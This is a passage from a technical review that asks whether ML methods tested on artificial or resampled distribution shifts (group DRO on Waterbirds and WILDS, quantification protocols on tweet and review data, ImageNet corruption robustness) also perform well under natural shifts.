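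The original columns are a useful baseline on the natural shifts, where they lost 13% to 18%. Malarkkan and colleagues write that GRFG did worse than the original columns in two of the three new settings, but by their own figures it did worse in all three.

In their noise tests, Malarkkan and colleagues added random noise to the values in the table, so the artificial shifts are altered-input shifts. They call this a covariate shift, but noise can change P(y | x) too. If ages contain random errors, some people recorded as 30 are really 25 or 35, so the share of high earners among people recorded as 30 may change. Malarkkan and colleagues checked that the link between causes and outcome changed by less than 0.1 in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But in the example with age and income, a Y|X shift of about that size lowered accuracy by 15 points.

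They also deliberately changed the link between causes and outcome. CAFE kept its advantage under small and moderate changes but lost it under the largest. Its good results with added noise may therefore not carry over to places where the right answers for the same inputs differ a lot, such as Puerto Rico in the WhyShift data.

TAFFY is a possible test of whether training on resampled data helps. Li and colleagues trained it partly on synthetic tables to which they had applied exponential weights. It had the best average rank on all eleven collections of benchmark datasets they used. In a separate comparison on one collection, adding the varied training tables improved the average rank from 2.40 to 2.17 (lower is better).

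These are standard benchmarks, so the results don't show whether TAFFY handles natural shifts better. Li and colleagues also changed the causal process that generated some of the varied tables, so the improvement can't be credited to reweighting alone. Within each training task, the labelled examples and the examples to predict came from the same mix of populations. TAFFY learned to handle varied data, but it wasn't trained to predict for a population that differed from its labelled examples. To test whether reweighting helps, researchers could train one version with the reweighted tables and one without, then give both versions labelled examples from California and compare their predictions for Puerto Rico.

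## Do methods that win on resampled group benchmarks also win on natural shifts?

In the WhyShift tests on tabular data, DRO did well under the resampled age shift but seldom on data from new places. Training methods that protect small groups show a similar pattern on images and text. Group DRO, a leading example, greatly raises worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds and CelebA benchmarks, but it beat ordinary training on only one of the ten WILDS datasets. A large study by Jeon and colleagues is more encouraging, though 165 of its 168 pairs of training and test data involve artificial shifts.

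### Waterbirds and CelebA

In Waterbirds, a model must classify birds as landbirds or waterbirds. The images are pictures of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with most landbirds in front of land and most waterbirds in front of water. A model that uses only the background can do well on most training images, but it fails on the rare waterbirds that appear on land. Because of the pasting, Waterbirds is partly an altered-input test.

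CelebA contains unaltered photographs of celebrities. The usual task is to decide whether a person has blond hair. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training images, so a model may learn to treat a male face as evidence against blond hair. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) argue in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark because its labels reinforce harmful views about gender.

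High average accuracy can hide low accuracy on the worst group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but only 62.6% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.9% and 47.7%.

### How the training methods work

The main methods differ in which training examples they emphasise and whether they need group labels:

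- Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), counts every example equally, so a group with 1% of the examples has little influence on the result.
- Group reweighting gives each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. In Waterbirds, an image from the smallest group (56 images) counts about 62 times as much as one from the largest (3,498). Resampling has much the same effect by drawing rare examples more often.
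- Group DRO minimises the error on the worst group. It increases the weight of whichever groups have the highest error during training, so a small group that the model already handles well gets no special treatment.
- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) starts with an ordinary network and retrains only its last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group.
- Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, for example with different cropping, rotation or colours. It needs no group labels.

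Two further methods are designed to make a network treat all groups alike. CORAL penalises differences between groups in the means and covariances of the network's internal features. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalises features for which the best last layer differs between groups.

Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.8% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA in experiments by Bell and colleagues. The figures above for ordinary training come from a different study, but differences in setup are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 40 points on CelebA.

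### Group DRO on WILDS

Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with CORAL, IRM and group DRO on the WILDS datasets. The measure varies between datasets, but higher is always better.

| Dataset and test | Ordinary | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1, cell images from new experiments | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
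| OGB-MolPCBA, molecules with new structures | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat, new fields | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments, worst demographic group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW, later years and worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap, new countries | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon, new reviewers | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150, code from new projects | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

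Group DRO was the best method on CivilComments and worse than ordinary training on the other nine datasets. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, which was 6 to 8 points on Camelyon17. The 7-point loss on iWildCam is less likely to be due to chance.

CivilComments is also the dataset most like CelebA. Models classify online comments as toxic or not, and the comments are grouped by the demographic identities they mention. Every group in the test data is also in the training data, so only the proportions change. CORAL and IRM did well on CivilComments too, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to the software, which sampled the rare group more often.

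When the rare group is already in the training data, giving it more weight directly prepares the model for the test. In Camelyon17, the groups are hospitals, and the test hospital is not in the training data. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever training hospital has the highest error, but that hospital may be no more like the test hospital than the others are.

These results show that group DRO's success under changes in group proportions is a poor reason to expect success at a new hospital. They don't show that it fails under changes in group proportions, which is what it was designed to handle.

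### Gains depend on the type of shift

Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on twelve datasets, training more than 10,000 models. In their hardest setting, neither the training data nor the tuning data had group labels, so methods that need them treated each class as a group. Across the datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% with ordinary training, 64.5% with group DRO and 66.2% with DFR.

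To find out where the gains came from, they split each network into its last layer and the earlier layers, which turn an image or text into features. They trained each part on either ordinary or balanced data. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in points, compared with ordinary training.

| Main problem in the dataset | Balanced features | Balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
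| Rare attribute value | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Rare class | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute value missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The gains from balancing the last layer suggest that ordinary training already learns useful features for the first and third problems, but gives them the wrong weights. A network may recognise a waterbird's shape and still rely too much on the water. When an attribute value is missing from training, there are no examples of it to rebalance, and balancing didn't help. This problem is the most like data from a new camera or hospital.

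Results for individual methods are less uniform. On Living-17, the BREEDS task that tests models on unfamiliar subclasses of animals, a method that reweights the data while retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 27.7% to 33.1%. On NICO++, which has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts such as grass, rock and autumn, 14 of 16 alternative methods scored lower than ordinary training.

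### Disagreement between benchmarks

Bell and colleagues used scores published by Yang and colleagues to check whether methods keep their rank from one artificial benchmark to another. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and results on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. If methods don't keep their rank across artificial benchmarks, it is hard to see why they would keep it under a natural shift.

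The average worst-group accuracy was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, and it varied between methods by a similar amount on both. Neither test was too easy to separate the methods, so saturation doesn't explain the disagreement.

The reversal for DFR may be partly due to the setup and noise, though. In the same study by Yang and colleagues, DFR scores highest on both benchmarks in the setting without group labels. When Bell and colleagues retrained the methods, LISA, which blends pairs of training examples, won on Waterbirds instead of DFR. On NICO++, three runs of one method all scored 25.0% and three of another all scored 33.3%, which suggests that the worst group has only a handful of test images.

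Bell and colleagues report similar disagreement between the WILDS datasets. This evidence is weaker because it comes from the comparison in the table above, which has only four methods. With so few methods, almost any correlation could arise by chance, as with the four models in the earlier worked example.

### Three criteria for a useful benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for deciding which spurious-correlation benchmarks to trust:

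- Ordinary training should fail on some groups. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- Different methods should get different scores. Here the measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- The benchmark should agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones. They call this convergent validity.

The third criterion requires a definition of similarity. A simple count of how often birds and backgrounds go together would miss part of the problem, because a strong correlation does no harm if the model can't detect the background. Bell and colleagues therefore train one model ordinarily and another with group reweighting, and compare how well the two predict the labels of the worst test group:

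K = log [P(Y | X, reweighted model) / P(Y | X, ordinary model)].

Here X and Y are the worst group's inputs and labels. K is high if reweighting makes the correct labels much more probable, which suggests that the spurious correlation was a large part of the difficulty. It is near zero if reweighting makes no difference. When the researchers tested K on altered versions of Waterbirds, it fell as they added noise to the backgrounds and rose as they added noise to the birds.

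They then measured how quickly each benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks fell as the difference in K grew. The last column of the table gives this rate, and higher values mean greater convergent validity.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
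| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG, changed backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI, pairs of sentences | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three criteria, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants to have no useful spurious correlation, so its failure is a reassuring check on the method. They also point out that MultiNLI was never intended to test for spurious correlations.

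The paper gives no numerical cut-offs, and some of the decisions look close. MetaShift passes and Animals vs. Plants fails, although their spreads across methods are almost identical. More importantly for natural shifts, convergent validity compares benchmarks only with each other. Artificial benchmarks could agree perfectly because they all measure the same skill, even if that skill doesn't help a model at a new hospital.

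### Choosing the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues recommend that a developer with a new dataset calculate K, find the benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that does best on that benchmark. They tested this on eight datasets by treating each in turn as the new one. They compared it with always using group DRO, the best method on average over all benchmarks, and with always using resampling, the best on average over the valid ones.

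Choosing the method that won on the closest benchmark gave the best worst-group accuracy, or tied for it, on five of the eight datasets. Averaged over all eight, the chosen method was about 0.35 points better than group DRO but about 0.5 points worse than resampling. Most of that shortfall came from MetaShift, where the chosen method, LISA, reached 72.3% and resampling reached 80.0%. One of the five successes was unusually easy, because the closest benchmark to Waterbirds was Citybirds, a copy of it with urban and rural backgrounds.

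One of the eight datasets, Dollar Street, contains photographs of household objects from around the world, grouped by geographic region, so the differences between its groups are real. Group DRO reached 58.65% in the worst region, resampling 58.81% and the method from the closest benchmark 59.25%. The order supports the advice, but the scores span only 0.6 points and have no margins of error. Every method also used training images from all the regions, so Dollar Street doesn't test performance in a new one.

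K would be hard to use for a new hospital in any case, because calculating it requires group labels and labelled examples from the worst group. A developer who had those could test the candidate methods on them instead.

In this study, resampling, reweighting, group DRO and a method that retrains the last layer on balanced classes scored well and fairly consistently across the benchmarks, while several more complex methods did well only on some.

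### Evidence that gains carry over

Jeon and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. They tested 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test data, training more than 100,000 models in all. They report that a method that helps under one kind of shift tends to help under others, even if it was designed for only one. They also found that simple data augmentation did best overall.

Most of this evidence is about whether results carry over from one artificial shift to another. Only three pairs, from iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17, have natural shifts. The claim that results carry over is based on charts of accuracy under tied, rare and missing attributes and their combinations. Jeon and colleagues don't give a correlation between performance on the artificial shifts and on the natural ones.

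However, a rough calculation from their published averages gives a correlation, across the sixteen specialised training methods, between accuracy on the five artificial datasets and accuracy on the three natural ones. It is about 0.64 for networks pretrained on ImageNet and about 0.45 for networks trained from scratch. With so few methods, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 0.22 to 0.86 for the pretrained networks and from about −0.06 to 0.77 for those trained from scratch.

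The correlation without pretraining comes entirely from three methods, including IRM, that did very badly on the natural data. If we leave them out, it falls to about −0.05, so the resampled tests could help a developer avoid some poor methods but not choose among the rest. With pretraining, leaving out the same three methods barely changes the correlation (0.69). This is the study's best evidence that methods that do well on resampled tests also do well on natural shifts.

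The results for augmentation also depend on pretraining:

| Average accuracy | Artificial, from scratch | Artificial, pretrained | Natural, from scratch | Natural, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| Four augmentation methods | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| Group DRO | 63.3 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 64.4 |

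With pretraining, augmentation beat the ordinary ResNet18 by 6.7 points on the natural data. Without pretraining, augmentation was 2.7 points worse on the natural data, despite a gain of 7.4 points on the artificial data.

Even the gain with pretraining may be overstated. Jeon and colleagues write that all the algorithms used ResNet18 as their base network. But in their measurements on iWildCam, the augmentation methods used exactly as much memory as the larger ResNet50, about three and a half times as much as ResNet18. If those methods ran on ResNet50, they should be compared with its 67.8%, and augmentation gained only half a point. That gain would come entirely from Camelyon17, since augmentation did slightly worse than ResNet50 on the other two datasets.

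Another reason for caution is that augmentation also helped ResNet18 when the researchers introduced no shift. Many of the artificial training sets were small, and augmentation is especially useful when data are scarce, though tests with somewhat larger sets showed similar trends. Much of the benefit may still be higher accuracy in general, which would give a method positive relative robustness but little or no effective robustness.

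Without training on these datasets, seven vision-language models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, averaged 82% on the artificial ones and 32% on the natural ones. With its best prompt, each model could tell men from women in celebrity photographs at least 93% of the time, but the models had trouble with tumour slides and satellite images. Further training on iWildCam raised the score of one of the seven, LLaVA-1.5, from 4.6% to 91.1% on that dataset, so unfamiliar subject matter was much of the problem.

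*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) contradicts the idea that gains generally carry over. It tested image models on pictures with several misleading cues, such as a background and an accompanying object that both tend to appear with the label. Methods that reduced a model's reliance on one cue often increased its reliance on another. Jeon and colleagues combined different kinds of skew but didn't tie two attributes to the label at once, so their tests could have missed this problem.

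### Different datasets, metrics and tuning data

The choice of natural datasets can make ordinary training look better than it would in some real cases. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that ordinary training often wins on popular benchmarks because few of them contain a change in spurious correlations that would hurt it. A method that ignores the background of an image has no advantage if the background is just as informative at the new location. The WILDS results therefore don't rule out that group methods help under a natural shift that does break a spurious correlation.

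The studies also use different metrics. Bell and colleagues use worst-group accuracy, whereas Jeon and colleagues use ordinary accuracy on artificial test sets where all attribute combinations are equally common. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have higher accuracy on balanced groups but lower worst-case precision (precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct).

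For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model finds 60 of them and wrongly flags 45 healthy people. A second model finds 85 but wrongly flags 135. If the groups are the ill and the healthy, worst-group accuracy rises from 60% with the first model to 85% with the second, while precision falls from 57% to 39%. The second model wins on a group benchmark, but a clinic with few specialists might prefer the first.

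Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. In most group benchmarks, developers use labelled data from every group to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without group labels, the lowest accuracy on any class is a good substitute. Yang and colleagues found that stopping by this rule lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points on six datasets, compared with the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered it by an average of 15 points, and by 31 on CheXpert. By comparison, the best method in their main results averaged about 6 points more than ordinary training.

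A developer preparing for a new hospital usually has no labelled data from it. Koh and colleagues therefore tuned their methods on data with a separate but similar shift, such as photographs from a third set of cameras. They found this worked as well as or better than tuning on the training cameras. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found the opposite on DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets. Koh and colleagues suggest the results may differ because DomainBed has only a few sources, such as cartoons and photographs, so performance on one may not predict performance on another.

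Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods on DomainBed. They consider a method incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that DomainBed's protocol doesn't explicitly deal with pretrained weights, which can leak information about the supposedly unseen test data. A method could then appear to handle a shift because its network saw similar images during pretraining.

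### Results from 2025 and 2026

Developers of new methods still rely heavily on the older benchmarks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) introduces a method with the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and a set of coloured digits. For every method compared, the researchers chose the final model by its worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. These results add to the evidence about resampled and altered images but don't show how the method performs on images from a new place or time.

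Two studies from 2026 compare specialised methods with ordinary training when the training and test data come from different sources. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested methods that recognise a person's activity from phone sensors. No alternative training objective was significantly better than ordinary training in either of two settings, and several were significantly worse in one of them. The most competitive, an enhanced form of ordinary training called ERM++, gained an average of 0.8 points in that setting, which was not statistically significant. Its largest gain was 2.3 points, with one type of network.

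*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports better results for specialised methods. In one comparison, models that combine several types of input were trained on one of three sources and tested on another. Ordinary training averaged 51.3%, while all eight specialised methods averaged between 53.1% and 57.0%. For one of the six combinations of training and test source, however, only one specialised method beat ordinary training, and by less than a point. The reference model labelled "oracle" averaged 71.1%, so even the best specialised method closed less than a third of the gap between ordinary training and the oracle.

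## Does testing on resampled class proportions predict performance when proportions change naturally?

Researchers who develop methods for estimating class proportions mostly test them by resampling. In a comparison on tweets, the ranking of methods under resampled proportions was almost unrelated to their ranking under the original ones. Natural proportions often change much less than resampled ones. The examples within a class may also change, which resampling by class doesn't reproduce.

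### Estimating how common each class is

Quantification is the task of estimating each class's prevalence, which is its share of a set of examples. For example, a health agency may want to know what percentage of patients have a disease this month, without needing to know which ones.

The simplest method, classify and count, runs a classifier on every example and counts how many it assigns to each class. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones. If 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 40 of them and 19 healthy people, so the estimate is 5.9% instead of 5%. If 950 are ill, it flags 760 of them and one healthy person, so the estimate is 76.1% instead of 95%.

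The method is nearly right at one prevalence and far off at another, so testing it at a single prevalence is a poor way to judge its accuracy. If proportions never changed, quantification would be unnecessary, because the share in the training data would already be the answer.

Adjusted count corrects the estimate. If p is the true prevalence, t the share of ill patients that the classifier detects and f the share of healthy ones it flags, then the flagged share is c = t p + f (1 − p), so

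p = (c − f) / (t − f).

In the second group, this gives (0.761 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.95. The correction works under label shift because ill and healthy patients each look as they did before, so t and f stay the same.

Three other methods come up repeatedly:

- Probabilistic count adds up the classifier's probabilities, so a patient with a 30% chance of being ill counts as 0.3 of a case.
- Adjusted probabilistic count corrects that sum in the same way as adjusted count.
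- SLD, named after its three inventors, starts from the training proportions. It adjusts each example's probabilities to the current estimate of the proportions, averages them to get a new estimate, and repeats this until the two agree.

### Two protocols for choosing the proportions

George Forman introduced what is now called the artificial-prevalence protocol in 2005. With two classes, it works as follows:

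1. Choose a range of prevalences for the positive class, such as 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%.
2. For each prevalence, draw many test samples that match it, picking examples at random within each class.
3. Run the method on each sample and record how far its estimate is from the true prevalence.
4. Average the errors over all samples.

Resampling selects examples by class alone, so it produces a pure label shift. The natural-prevalence protocol keeps the proportions found in the data. It often yields only one test per dataset, though researchers with dated examples can test on each week or month separately.

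Researchers studying label shift with many classes often draw the class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, as Lipton and colleagues did. A small value of its parameter α puts most examples in a few classes, a large value makes the classes nearly equal in size, and α = 1 makes every combination of proportions equally likely. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* points out that the artificial-prevalence protocol also covers the whole range of proportions, with tighter control over the exact values.

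Testing evenly across the range gives a prevalence of 95% as much weight as one of 5%, even where only 5% ever occurs. Suppose the share of ill patients at a clinic is always 5%, and the clinic estimates it from samples of 100 patients with the classifier above. Classify and count is off by 1.4 percentage points on average, and adjusted count by 1.6, because dividing by t − f magnifies chance variation in the number of flagged patients. In samples with 95% ill patients, classify and count is off by about 19 points and adjusted count by about 3.6. Adjusted count has a much lower average error if both prevalences count equally, but this clinic would do slightly better with classify and count.

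### The tweet sentiment re-evaluation

In *Tweet Sentiment Quantification*, Moreo and Sebastiani (2020) repeated a 2016 comparison by Gao and Sebastiani of eight methods for estimating the shares of positive, neutral and negative tweets, using eleven Twitter datasets. The 2016 study ran one test per dataset, at the natural class proportions. Moreo and Sebastiani instead tested all 231 combinations of the three shares in steps of 5%, drawing 25 samples of 100 tweets for each combination, or 5,775 samples per dataset.

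The table gives each method's average rank by absolute error, where 1 is best and 8 is worst. The three SVM methods train a classifier directly on a measure related to quantification error and then count its predictions.

| Method | Natural prevalence (2016) | Artificial prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic count | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| Adjusted probabilistic count | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Adjusted count | 3.6 | 2.8 |
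| SVM(KLD) | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Classify and count | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| SLD | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| SVM(NKLD) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| SVM(Q) | 7.1 | 6.8 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.06, but with only eight methods, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.67 to 0.73. Removing one method, probabilistic count, raises the correlation to about 0.56.

Moreo and Sebastiani attribute the difference to the size of the shifts. On average, a class's share differed from its share in the training data by 3 points in the 2016 tests and by 23.5 points in the artificial samples. The errors of unadjusted methods grew steadily with the size of the shift, while those of adjusted methods stayed fairly stable. For shifts as small as those in the 2016 tests, the methods performed similarly.

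If size is the explanation, the two rankings should agree better where the natural shift is large. The largest natural shift was in the SemEval2014 dataset, where one class grew from 37% to 53%. There the natural test had the same top three methods as the artificial tests, in the same order: adjusted probabilistic count, adjusted count and SLD. Probabilistic count, which came first or second on the other ten datasets, came sixth. The rank correlation was 0.69. But this is a single test, and on the dataset with the next largest shift (6.3 points on average), the correlation was about zero.

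The studies also differ in how they chose the methods' settings. Moreo and Sebastiani tuned every method on artificial samples, but Gao and Sebastiani had not drawn any such samples. The test proportions may therefore not explain the whole difference in results.

### Are artificial proportions too implausible?

Critics of the artificial protocol object that it produces class proportions nobody would meet in practice. For instance, some of its samples contain only neutral tweets.

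Moreo and Sebastiani reply that natural tests provide too little evidence. A quantification method makes one estimate per set, so testing it on eleven sets is like testing a classifier on eleven documents. This is a good reason to distrust the 2016 ranking, but a weaker argument for the new one, because all 63,525 artificial samples come from the same eleven test sets. With that many samples, we can measure very precisely how the methods perform under the chosen proportions, but we get no new cases of natural change.

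They also argue that covering every proportion is the fairest choice when nobody knows how proportions will change. But weighting all proportions equally is also an assumption, and users often know something about which proportions are likely. The clinic above, for example, has never had a month in which 95% of its patients were ill.

They also argue that a trivial method, which ignores the test data and returns the training proportions, would do well under natural prevalence and might even beat every serious method. On the GASP dataset in the 2016 test, it would have been off by 0.9 points, whereas SVM(KLD), which ranked fourth of eight there, was off by 1.7. This shows that the natural test was easy. But if the proportions in someone's data change that little, the trivial method is a sensible choice, and an average over artificial samples would hide this.

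Much of this disagreement goes away if researchers report errors separately for each size of shift, as Moreo and Sebastiani also did in their plots. A user can then look only at the range that seems realistic.

Large changes in proportions do occur naturally. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the example of training data from a case-control study, where researchers fix the numbers of infected and healthy people in advance. A model trained on equal numbers of each may have to estimate the prevalence in a random sample of the population, where few people are infected. The artificial protocol suits this situation well, provided that infected people in the study resemble those in the population.

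Natural tests can also be numerous. In 2015, Esuli and Sebastiani divided a year of documents into 52 weeks and estimated the prevalence of 99 classes in each, which gave 5,148 tests, but most of these had very little shift. Such collections are also rare and expensive to label.

### When the classes themselves change

The artificial protocol keeps the mix of examples within each class fixed, but natural changes may alter it. Ecologists, for example, use quantification to estimate the shares of different kinds of plankton in seawater, and they often group many species into one class. If the class grows because one species has multiplied, its typical member looks different from before. The rates t and f that the adjustment relies on may then be wrong.

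According to *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025), researchers have tested most quantification methods under label shift and paid much less attention to covariate and Y|X shifts. One exception is *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, in which González, Moreo and Sebastiani compared how well six methods estimate the share of positive reviews among Amazon reviews of books and electronics. One of the six, DyS, looks for the mixture of positive and negative examples whose classifier scores best match those in the test sample.

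The table shows the average error in percentage points. The first column shows a pure label shift, averaged over both directions. In the second, the classifier was trained only on electronics reviews and tested only on book reviews, with 50% positive in both. The last two combine a change of product with a rise in the share of positive reviews from 50% to 75%.

| Method | Label shift of 50 points | Electronics to books | Half as large a change of product, plus label change | Electronics to books, plus label change |
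|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 16.7 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 23.1 |
| Adjusted count | 8.8 | 14.7 | 3.8 | 22.5 |
| Probabilistic count | 16.1 | 6.5 | 11.3 | 21.3 |
| Adjusted probabilistic count | 3.9 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| DyS | 2.9 | 14.2 | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| SLD | 2.7 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 23.6 |

SLD was the best method under label shift and the worst when only the product changed. The rank correlation between the first two columns is −0.77. Someone who chose SLD for its results on resampled proportions would typically have estimated that 30% or 70% of the book reviews in a draw were positive when half were.

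González and his co-authors conclude that SLD and adjusted probabilistic count are still preferable when products and proportions change together. The third column supports this, but in the last column, where the change of product was complete, SLD had the largest error and even the best method was off by almost 19 points.

They also imitated the plankton case by adding or removing positive reviews of only one product. The adjusted methods got worse, while the two simple methods, "classify and count" and "probabilistic count", got better by coincidence. When positive reviews became rare, for example, the simple methods tended to overestimate their proportion, but most of the remaining positive reviews were about the product on which the classifier missed more positives, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

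Changing how many stars a review needed to count as positive produced a Y|X shift, and every method's error grew with the size of the change. The methods could not have learned from the unlabelled test reviews that a three-star review no longer counted as positive, so no amount of testing on resampled proportions would have prepared them for this shift.

### Recent tests and natural change over time

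Researchers still use the artificial protocol. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, start from the problem of tracking a virus as it becomes resistant to an antibody treatment, then test their method on HIV sequences and product reviews at 101 prevalences from 0% to 100%. In one review collection, 98.2% of the training reviews and 93.5% of the test reviews were originally positive, but only 11 of the 101 prevalences are 90% or higher. The HIV tests also don't cover new resistant strains, whose sequences may differ from those of the resistant viruses in the training data, because resampling only reuses old sequences.

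The LeQua competitions compare methods from different teams on shared data. *An overview of LeQua 2024* (Esuli, Moreo Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes three tasks with label shift and one with covariate shift. The first two label-shift tasks use artificial class proportions. In the third, teams estimate the shares of one-star to five-star reviews, and each of the 5,000 test samples contains 200 reviews of a single product in their natural proportions. The organisers kept the natural proportions partly because they had too few reviews per product to resample without many duplicates.

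One team finished in the top three on all four tasks, so a team can do well under both protocols. But the tasks also differ in their classes and error measures, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the protocol. Rerunning the third task with artificial proportions, on products with enough reviews, would be a better test.

The closest thing to a test on natural change is *Quantification Over Time*, by Li, Gharakheili and Batista, in the *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Learning to Quantify* (Bunse, González and colleagues, 2024). Li and colleagues argue that people mostly use quantification to follow a trend, which the artificial protocol doesn't match. Their seven datasets are in time order and include tweets about Apple, hourly bike rentals and catches from a mosquito trap.

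One result from tests on resampled data also held for the mosquito data. Classify and count underestimated the share of one species when it was high and overestimated it when it was low.

The ranking of the better methods was less stable. In the label-shift tests on Amazon reviews, DyS had a lower error than adjusted count at 17 of 21 sizes of shift. On five of the time-ordered datasets, with two classifiers each, DyS did better in five of the ten comparisons and adjusted count did better in the other five. The two studies used different datasets and classifiers, so natural change may not be the reason the rankings differed.

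Li, Gharakheili and Batista also combined each new estimate with a moving average of earlier ones, which lowered the error in most of their 56 combinations of dataset, classifier and method. With one of the two classifiers, the error of DyS on the Apple tweets fell from 17.1 to 11.3 points. The artificial protocol would show none of this gain, because it draws each sample's proportions independently of the previous sample's.

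## Does robustness to altered images predict robustness to newly collected images?

The largest direct test of whether artificial robustness predicts natural robustness comes from image recognition. Its artificial shifts alter the input, for example with blur, noise or simulated fog, so the results don't carry over directly to resampled tests. In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that a model's robustness to altered images was a poor predictor of its robustness to new photographs and a moderate predictor of its robustness to video frames. Hendrycks and colleagues replied that training on altered images does help with some natural shifts, especially drawings and other artwork.

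### The ImageNet testbed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks that recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. These included 78 ordinary models, 86 with some treatment meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set. Testing them in 213 conditions produced about a billion predictions.

Most of the conditions are corruptions at different strengths. The 20 kinds include several types of noise and blur, snow, fog, and changes in brightness and contrast. For 18 of them, the researchers used two versions, one applied directly to the image in memory and one from a public dataset of images saved with JPEG compression. They also included photographs redrawn in artistic styles, and adversarial attacks, which search for tiny changes that make a particular model fail.

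The natural shifts come from five collections of unaltered images:

- ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure.
- ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual poses and cluttered rooms.
- ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust contain frames from videos. In one test, a model classifies single frames. In another, it gets credit for a frame only if it is also right about up to 20 neighbouring frames that look almost the same.
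- ImageNet-A contains web photographs that a ResNet-50 network got wrong.

Ordinary models' accuracy on the first four collections closely tracked their standard accuracy. A line through their scores explained nearly all the variation on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet and on single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 83% on single frames from YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues used these lines as the baselines for effective robustness, the accuracy a model has beyond what its standard accuracy predicts. They then left out the ordinary models and checked whether the rest had high effective robustness on the same artificial and natural tests.

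### The eight correlations

| New images | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

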